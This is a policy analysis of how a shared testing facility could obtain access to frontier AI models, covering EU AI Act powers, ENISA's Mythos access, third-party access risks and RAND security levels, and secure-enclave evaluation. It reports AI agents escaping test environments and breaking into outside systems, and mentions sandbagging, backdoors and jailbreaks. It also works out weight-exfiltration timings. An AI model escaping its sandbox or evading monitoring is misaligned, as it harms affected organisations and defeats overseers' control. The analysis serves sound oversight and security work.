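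Individual members had better access than the network did. The British and American institutes published their joint pre-release test of a Claude model in the same month as the pilot. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to it, according to The Star, so most of the network's members had none. Perhaps nobody ever asked a developer to extend such access to the whole network.

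Even with open models, not all the members ran the tests. Adan and colleagues found from the published reports that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the main tests, while Kenya and Canada had no recorded model runs. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them. The reports may leave out some of the smaller members' work, and Canada, a rich country, may have preferred its role. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models. But a developer worried about leaks would probably ask the facility to limit access to one small team, and the other member states would then have to rely on that team's account of what it saw.

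### Testing through somebody else's interface

The institutes could choose almost every setting when testing open models, but a facility using a developer's API would control fewer. The pilot's list of things that can change a score includes the exact model version, the hardware and the quantisation, which means storing the weights with less precision to save computing power. On an API, the developer decides all of these and could change them during a test without the facility noticing. The facility would therefore need the developer to freeze one version for the whole testing window and put its settings in writing.

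The facility would also need control over sampling settings. Charnock and colleagues place these at level 2 in their scheme, so with only level 1 access the facility might not be able to repeat the test of temperature, which strongly affected Model E. It would also need a large query allowance, because each attempt in the hacking tests could use up to 2.5 million tokens. Ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks could therefore take up to a billion tokens for one model at one setting. Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens per attempt brought almost no extra successes, but UK AISI warns that a low limit could hide the abilities of stronger models.

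Most of the faults in these exercises would have made a model look safer than it was. Cut-off reasoning, weak prompts and broken test environments lowered ability scores, and the AI markers were usually more lenient than humans. A facility that accepted a developer's default settings would risk the same kind of error in a bioweapons test, where a low score might clear the model for release.

One of the AI markers in the third exercise was a closed model, presumably running on its developer's computers. A facility testing an unreleased model could hardly send the transcripts to a rival company. It would have to use an open-weight marker on its own machines or rely more on human experts, who are slower.

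To find such faults, testers also need to be open with each other. The Canadian institute has argued for as much transparency as possible about evaluations, but it would withhold sensitive material such as datasets on hacking or on chemical and biological weapons. A facility would work mostly with that kind of material, and its agreement with the developer might also restrict who could read the transcripts. In the pilot, Singapore's first maths score was wrong but looked plausible on its own. The mistake was found because two other institutes had run the same test and all three could read each other's logs. A facility would therefore want at least two of its teams to have access to the model.

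## The European Union's legal right to demand access

The British and American institutes and their network have tested closed models only when the developer agreed or had already put the model on sale. The European Union is the only multinational body that can order a developer to provide access, under the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent developers many formal questions, but there was no public sign that it had ordered an evaluation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Anthropic's Mythos model by negotiating.

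### How the AI Office can order an evaluation

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The AI Office may check whether a developer is meeting its obligations if the developer's response to a formal request for information is insufficient. It may also investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models to the list. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office about a model, but the AI Office can act without an alert.

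A compliance evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. The Commission asks the developer for its documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance, as Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* sets out.
2. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office consults the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It doesn't need the Board's consent.
3. The AI Office may first discuss the developer's internal tests and safeguards with the company.
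4. The Commission requests access to the model. It has to state its reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.
5. The AI Office, or outside experts whom the Commission appoints, test the model.

An investigation of systemic risks can skip the request for documents.

The only technical means of access that Article 92 mentions are APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code would be of little use without the weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules, allows the Commission to ask for access to the weights, to the computers that host the model and to the model's internal state while it runs, including the ability to change that state. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. That includes white-box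 access, the deepest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues defined.

The detailed rules also address several practical problems the national institutes ran into. The Commission can set minimum speeds for the model's responses, so a developer can't slow a test down by rationing queries. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' questions, whereas AISI could only ask for this. The rules forbid constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". They don't mention unmitigated versions by name, but a model's refusal to answer questions about bioweapons would probably count as such a constraint.

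It is less clear whether the Commission could demand its own copy of the weights. "Access to model weights" might only mean using the weights on the developer's computers. A developer could also argue in court that the detailed rules go beyond Article 92, which doesn't mention weights. The access also has to be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, so the Commission would have to explain why more limited access wouldn't be enough.

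### Who may do the testing

The Commission can appoint experts directly from its scientific panel, choose them after an open call, or hire them through ordinary procurement. The experts must keep business secrets confidential and have adequate security. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

The independence rules may make it hard to appoint experienced experts. When the European Commission chooses an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. But the most experienced testers of frontier models, such as Apollo Research, are mostly those that developers have hired. The AI Office will have to either accept some of these ties or rely on less experienced testers.

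The EU's own evaluation unit was small, with 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Fines and dates

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the upper limit for fines:

maximum fine = the larger of 3% of annual worldwide turnover and €15 million

The fixed amount matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* lists failing to give the Commission access for an evaluation, whether intentionally or through negligence, as one of the grounds for a fine.

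A fine takes time because the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and can then go to court. The Commission has quicker options. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds on first examination that the developer has broken the law. It can also restrict a model already on sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled. A Commission spokesman mentioned recalls in September 2026 when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

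Developers' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The power to evaluate models began a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Digital Omnibus, a law the EU passed in 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028, but Cornelißen notes that it did not change the powers over general-purpose models. The detailed rules on access took effect on 10 August 2026.

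### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act also requires developers to evaluate their most capable models themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must meet the content of the Code's three chapters in some other way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

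The Code's safety and security chapter asks signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to activations, gradients and logits, and to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if the company has one. They should also get computing power, engineering support, information about the model and enough time, for example at least 20 working days, which is also the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend. After release, signatories should give some independent evaluators free access to keep studying the model's risks.

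These terms are close to what a shared facility would want, but they give developers a lot of discretion. The developer chooses the evaluators and initially decides what access is appropriate, although the AI Office can disagree later. The developer can also go without outside evaluators if the new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

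Most of the large Western developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and none of the large Chinese developers was on the list. A facility could easily obtain the Chinese developers' models, many of them open-weight, after release but not before.

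The AI Office is still working out what access outside evaluators should have. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop in January on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The questions include whether evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, how long they should stay and when the company may delay or redact their report.

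### Questions but no evaluation so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Cornelißen, they went to more than 30 companies, mostly ones that weren't already talking to the AI Office informally.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in October. Over the summer, AI agents at both companies had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected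 the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Office might not announce every evaluation, but given the word "only", it had probably not ordered one at either company.

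This has harmless explanations. The powers were only four months old, and the Commission can run a compliance evaluation only after the answers to its formal questions prove insufficient. The secure testing platform it is building with ENISA and its own research centre wasn't due until the end of the year. But three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote an open letter, summarised by Uuk, urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

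### ENISA's five-month wait for Mythos

ENISA's dealings with Anthropic began before the Commission could compel companies to provide access. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave selected organisations a preview so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. No EU body was among them at first. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice.

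On 29 May Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco and then offered ENISA access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA as the first EU agency to get Mythos. But Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on terms and on a secure way to use the model.

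Then the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its newest models. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) describes ENISA as cut off, while some companies that had joined early kept access to the preview. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations with which Anthropic had already shared Mythos. But an ENISA official had said at the start of June that the agency had no active access, so it probably lost only a promise of access.

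Washington lifted the order on 30 June, but ENISA still had to wait. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. This confirmation came five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and more than three months after it made the offer. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

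ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing, including whether the safeguards are on. Anthropic began supplying Mythos 5 to approved partners in June, so ENISA's findings will come too late to affect that release.

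ENISA's access looks voluntary, like AISI's. The Commission's power to demand access to a model is in Article 92 of the AI Act, which it doesn't appear to have used here. The Next Web treats the arrangement as an early example of the Act at work and credits Article 55, but that article sets out developers' duties.

### Whether compulsion would get a facility its models

A legal power to demand access can help even if nobody uses it, because a company that expects a formal demand has a reason to agree to an informal request first. According to the European Commission's guidance, the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Fines depend on worldwide turnover, and a developer would lose its European customers if its model were recalled. AISI could not threaten anything similar in September 2026, when the White House asked American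 developers to let the US government test their models first.

The Mythos case is weak evidence that this kind of pressure works. ENISA got the model 39 days after the Commission's powers took effect, which is consistent with the pressure having worked. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and the American order explains part of the delay. The Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference. OpenAI may have moved quickly with GPT-6 Astra partly because of the law, or just because it wanted to look more cooperative than its rival.

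A developer can also avoid EU demands for access by not releasing a model in Europe. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold its multimodal Llama models from the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, and the Commission probably could not have demanded access to a model that nobody was offering in Europe. Developers are most likely to restrict their most dangerous models, which are the ones a facility would most want to test. They are less likely to withhold ordinary commercial models, since few companies would want to give up the European market for long. Delaying a model's European release would also not protect Europeans from someone elsewhere using it to attack their computers.

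Testing before release is the most serious legal difficulty. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think this puts the escaped agents beyond the Act, because both companies were still testing. However, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. The rules on interim measures give that view some support, since they let the Commission prevent a model from reaching the market, which suggests it can sometimes act before a launch. But stopping a launch is a different power from demanding access for a test, and it requires signs that the developer has already broken the law. Article 92 would therefore give a facility a clear legal basis for demanding access to models already on sale in Europe, but it is unclear whether it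 covers the unreleased models the facility was set up to test.

Even a clear right would not help much if the developer's own government forbade access. Under the American order of June 2026, Anthropic could not let even its own foreign employees use the models. The Commission had no power to demand a model until August. If the US government issued a similar order now and the Commission demanded access to the same model, the developer might have to break either European or American law. The Commission could fine the company, but a fine would not give ENISA access to the model. Threatening to take the model off the market would not help either if the developer had already switched it off worldwide, as Anthropic did in June. The EU would have more leverage if the US government blocked foreign testers but let the company keep selling in Europe. The Commission could then make access a condition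 of those sales, though it would risk a trade dispute, since the US government already treats European technology rules as a trade issue.

An international facility might be able to get access through the EU's legal power. The criteria for outside experts mention their ownership and governance, which suggests that organisations can qualify as well as individuals. The Commission could therefore appoint the facility to carry out an evaluation. The facility would then have employee-level access, and the Commission could fine a developer that refused to provide it. But the facility would be working for the Commission and would have to keep the developer's secrets. It would probably need the Commission's permission to show its results to members outside the EU, as well as confidentiality agreements with those governments.

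## What developers risk when outsiders get access

Developers usually object to deep access on security grounds. Any outsider with access to a model might steal it, misuse it or expose a password to someone who will. This objection matters even where the law favours the testers, because a serious risk of theft would probably count against a demand for access by the European Commission.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps these risks for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted individual experts. The 39 participants included engineers, evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. Google, which has an interest in who gets to test its models, supported the project,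 but the paper argues against blanket restrictions on access.

The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government regulators, so it doesn't establish how risky a state-run facility would be. That is a large gap, because the facility's staff would come from states, and the paper lists state-sponsored groups as likely attackers in every category except accidents.

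### Seven risks and the access that creates them

Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven risks:

- Model theft: an attacker gets a working copy, either by copying the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation.
- Capability reconstruction: an attacker learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: an attacker alters the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.
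- Safety bypass: someone gets past the safeguards with a jailbreak, or with instructions hidden in a document that the model reads.
- Accidental exposure: someone discloses sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an attacker steals an evaluator's password or key.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access stays open after the test, and someone exploits it.

Most of their examples don't involve model testing. For credential compromise, they cite attackers who stole login tokens from a chatbot company in 2025 and used them to extract data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

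They then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk, and to "weaponisation", the use of a model for real attacks. "High" means that the attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means that the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are the ratings for four kinds of access, with a dash where the authors gave none:

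| Risk | Queries | Reading internals | Changing internals | Computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | Low |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
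| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | High |

The paper calls these ratings indicative, and some of them would change for a testing facility. It rates changing a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, since a tampered model would affect everyone who used it afterwards. But testers can fine-tune a separate copy that the developer deletes after the test, so the tampering never reaches customers. If the facility has a version of the model without safeguards, the risk of testers bypassing them matters little, and the danger is that someone else gets into the facility's account.

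The high rating for theft under "reading internals" is also a bit misleading because Hurel and colleagues put activations and weights in the same row. Anyone who can read all the weights can copy them, but a tester who trains a probe to look for sandbagging needs only the activations. If the developer's interface supplies only activations, theft becomes much harder, though not impossible.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key to several Anthropic models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own report. Mythos Preview was accessible with the key for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody accessed the model weights.

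An outside evaluator can also cause harm by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three break-ins by Claude models to a misconfigured third-party test environment that gave them internet access. The models were running without cyber safeguards for a test. Hurel and colleagues mostly set aside misbehaviour by the model itself, so their ratings don't cover this kind of incident. A facility would also run models without safeguards, so a developer could reasonably worry as much about the facility's mistakes as about espionage.

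### Safeguards and who provides them

The paper proposes technical, procedural and contractual safeguards and assigns each to the developer or to both sides. These are some of them:

| Risk | Developer alone | Developer and evaluator together |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs, secure enclaves, systems that block exports | Session logs, staff screening, rules on storing and destroying data |
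| Capability reconstruction | Narrow APIs, need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | A ban on collecting data for distillation |
| Safety bypass | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment | Time-limited testing, agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Weaponisation | Access that depends on clearance or the scope of the test | Vetting, prompt reports to the developer about dangerous abilities |
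| Accidental exposure | Enclaves, tools that block data leaks | Security training, a duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions | A security assessment of the evaluator before it gets access |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular checks, a procedure for closing accounts |

The developer provides all the technical safeguards, and the evaluator provides none on its own. This arrangement probably suits a small private evaluator. A facility would object, because session logs and reviews of query patterns would let the developer see its questions, some of which might be classified. As a compromise, the facility could keep the logs itself and show them to the developer only after a suspected breach.

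The paper describes changing a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, but its list of safeguards has no entry for model manipulation. Isolated fine-tuning would help, but the paper lists it as a safeguard against safety bypass.

### Why a stolen copy is different

Anthropic could cut off the contractors' key in April because the model was still running on computers the company controlled. A developer can't cut off access to stolen weights. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human error, technical error and inadequate protection. The case shows that vetting recipients is not enough, although a facility with one guarded copy would be much easier to secure than a group of researchers with their own downloads.

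In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts to study how weights can be protected. According to the report, a thief who obtains the weights avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

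### How long it takes to copy a model

Weights do have one property that helps the defender, which is their size. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models took up terabytes of storage. The time needed to copy a file over a network is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

Copying the weights of a hypothetical one-terabyte model would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. A security team that reviewed its traffic once a day could easily miss the faster copy, but would have about nine chances to catch the slower one before it finished. Limiting outgoing traffic therefore gives the team more time to detect a theft, and Anthropic lists such limits among its ten main controls on weights.

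The extra time is useful only if someone is watching. During a 28-day testing window, a 10-megabit connection can carry about 3 terabytes, enough for three copies of the model, so a facility would need to limit the total amount of data as well as the speed. A thief could also cut the copying time to about 2.3 days by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. Limits on network traffic would not stop someone from carrying the model out of the building on a disk.

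RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and almost free, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. How much the limits interfere depends partly on what testers need to send. A 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a 10-megabit connection can carry roughly 200 of them every second. Activations are much larger. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the activations for one token take up 2 megabytes, and those for a 1,000-token answer would take almost half an hour to send over the same connection. Testers could avoid this delay by running their probes where the model runs and exporting only the results.

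Traffic limits do little to prevent distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts an attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and these substantially improve another model at risky tasks. If each transcript were 100 kilobytes, a 10-megabit connection could transfer all 10,000 in about 13 minutes. Testers can collect that many during normal work, as Britain did in the international network's second exercise. Long reasoning is more useful for distillation than short answers, and a facility would want both, so it would have to guard its transcripts even if it never held any weights.

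### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
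| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Limits on output speed built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

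The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed a lot about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined major power. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has set out a first version of a standard, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, has proposed a US national effort to reach SL5.

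Developers don't usually publish a RAND security level, according to the FAR.AI talk *Security*. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can combine several undiscovered software flaws. It says no frontier developer can stop those attackers yet. Anthropic's stated protections are close to SL3 but weaker against insiders.

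The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 security for all developers, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* disputes even Anthropic's more modest claim. The post argues that model weights can be no safer than the cloud companies that host them. It says Anthropic has committed to protecting its weights from corporate spies at those companies, but probably can't.

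### What level a facility could reach

With enough money, a facility could plausibly reach SL3, because much of what RAND recommends at that level is established practice. Some SL4 measures might be easier for a facility than for a developer. RAND points out that developers struggle to isolate their weights because customers need the models online all the time. A facility has no customers, so it could keep a model offline except during tests that need the internet. Members' security agencies could also lend it staff who have dealt with state hackers.

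Staffing would be harder. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which an attacker gets its own person into the organisation. A spy has to get through a developer's recruitment process, but a member government might have the right to nominate staff at the facility. SL5 also requires protection equivalent to the American rules for top-secret intelligence, and the US government would probably not accept that an international team meets them. A facility could probably manage no more than SL3 with parts of SL4 in its first few years.

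Developers don't always control their own insiders' access well. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rated answers for Anthropic's vendors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biology. Only the vendors had vetted these people. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Giving a few dozen vetted testers access to an unmitigated model seems to add only modestly to that risk, though querying a model is much less dangerous than holding its weights.

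For weights, the number of people with access can matter as much as who they are. Suppose that each person has the same independent chance *q* of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose a developer gives 200 employees access, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the model. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 18 per cent. If a facility gives access to 20 testers who are each five times as likely to steal it, the chance is a little under 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access into the low tens.

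The facility's risk of theft would add to the developer's. In this example, the chance of a theft from one or the other is about 26 per cent. Developers have insiders too, which is a fair reply to the claim that a facility would be uniquely dangerous, but a second copy of the model still wouldn't be safe.

### The case for refusing weights

A developer has a good case for refusing to give the facility a copy of its weights. Most of that argument depends on there being a second copy, so it is a much weaker reason to refuse deep access to a model on the developer's own computers.

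The argument starts from the fact that nobody can undo a theft. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones come out, but if it can help someone make a biological weapon now, it will still be able to in a year. One good reply to the argument is that the harm depends on what people can already download. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's risk report thinks that GLM 5.3, which is freely available, is about as capable as Mythos 5. If he is right, the theft of Mythos 5 would do fairly little extra harm. The reply doesn't apply to a model that is well ahead of every open one.

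Developers can also argue that every extra copy of a model's weights is another target. RAND lists less secure copies among the ways that attackers get around good security. But developers already keep weights with several cloud companies, so one more copy might not add much risk, though only if the facility is at least as secure as those companies' data centres. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as it adds computing power from providers whose security is uneven.

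A facility that held models from several developers would be an especially attractive target. It could reduce the danger by holding one model at a time and deleting each after the test, but then it couldn't repeat its tests later.

Developers also risk exposing trade secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This is a good answer to a developer that refuses all deep access, but it doesn't justify handing over a copy of the model's weights, because leaked weights would let others run the model, while leaked accounts don't let anyone run the company's business. Keeping the weights with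 the developer doesn't protect every secret either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some valuable know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and testers who cooperate closely with a developer would have both.

Developers would also take much of the blame for a leak. Anthropic (2026) has proposed rules for advanced AI that would classify the theft of weights as a critical safety incident. The facility could accept legal responsibility for its copy of the weights, and its member states could promise compensation, but these measures would protect the developer's finances and not the public.

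The developer's best argument against handing over the weights is that testers don't need a copy, since white-box methods can also work through an interface. Holding a copy does give the testers independence from the developer. A facility that can get enough independence another way, such as through an enclave or a guarded site, has little reason to ask for the weights. If it can't, it has to decide whether it distrusts the developer enough to accept the risk of theft.

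## Testing inside secure enclaves

Secure enclaves might give a facility enough independence from the developer without giving it a readable copy of the weights. Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent over a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file before working on it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that in an enclave, the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The data should stay protected even if someone has taken over the operating system.

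AI developers and government institutes have tried this at least twice, in 2024 and 2026. Neither trial used a model at the frontier.

### The trials of 2024 and 2026

The 2024 trial involved Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes running it on an NVIDIA H100, an AI processor, in Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for AISI's secret tests. With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds.

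The partners in the 2024 trial wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation involving each other's secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not reach the main goal, which was to protect real secrets on both sides. It gives no score for GPT-2, though a score on five questions would have meant little.

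Google DeepMind announced a more realistic attempt on 27 August 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attempt used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights Google keeps private, on a single H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model first. It used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

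The participants are generous in calling the model "frontier-class". Flash-Lite models are Google's small, cheap models, and Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) had already covered a newer one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in March. The participants wrote the technical report themselves, and it gives no scores. Still, a large developer did put private weights into the same machine as an outsider's private questions. But Google risked little by using an old, small model, so the trial is weak evidence about what the company would do with its best model before release.

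### How the hardware proves what is running

The developer and the facility both need to know what a machine will do with their secrets before they send them, and attestation lets them check. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm a signature came from a genuine chip.

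As the machine starts, it takes a hash of each layer of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The usual method chains the hashes together:

m_k = H(m_(k−1) ‖ H(layer k))

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and m_k is the running value after layer k. Since each value depends on all the earlier ones, changing a driver in an early layer changes the final value. The chip signs the result with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that relies on this kind of chain for AI safety benchmarks in Amazon's cloud.

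A hash is useful to the two sides only if they know which software produces it. If the software is open source and compiles to exactly the same file every time, anyone can build it and compare the hashes. A single honest person can then expose a substituted program by publishing the mismatch.

Suppose the facility wants to run its bioweapons questions on an unreleased model. Following the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the evaluation would go roughly like this:

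1. The developer supplies a mock model, with the same interface as the real one but made-up contents, and the facility supplies mock questions. Engineers on both sides use these to write and debug their code.
2. One side starts the machine. It can switch the machine off at any time but gets no other special powers.
3. Both sides inspect the program, which will put the questions to the model, collect the answers and send them to agreed recipients. It can run only if both approve.
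4. Each side sends the machine a random number and asks for an attestation that includes it, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. Each side then checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.
5. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The developer uses this key to open an encrypted connection that only the enclave can read, and sends the weights. The facility sends its questions in the same way. Either side could instead load an encrypted file in advance and send only the key at this point.
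6. The program runs and releases the agreed results.
7. The machine shuts down and destroys the key to its memory, which makes anything left there unreadable.

The main safeguard is the order of steps 4 and 5. Each side checks the machine for itself before handing over anything valuable.

Enclaves could be especially useful to a facility with many member states. In the international network's joint exercises, some members ran no tests and relied on the reports of those that did. With enclaves, a member that ran no tests could check a signed record showing which program had produced a score, though it would still have to trust the people who wrote the questions.

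### What each side learns

| | Developer | Facility |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Already has them | Hidden |
| Code that runs the model | Already has it | Sees it, apart from approved redactions |
| Test questions | Hidden | Already has them |
| Marking code | Sees it, apart from approved redactions | Already has it |
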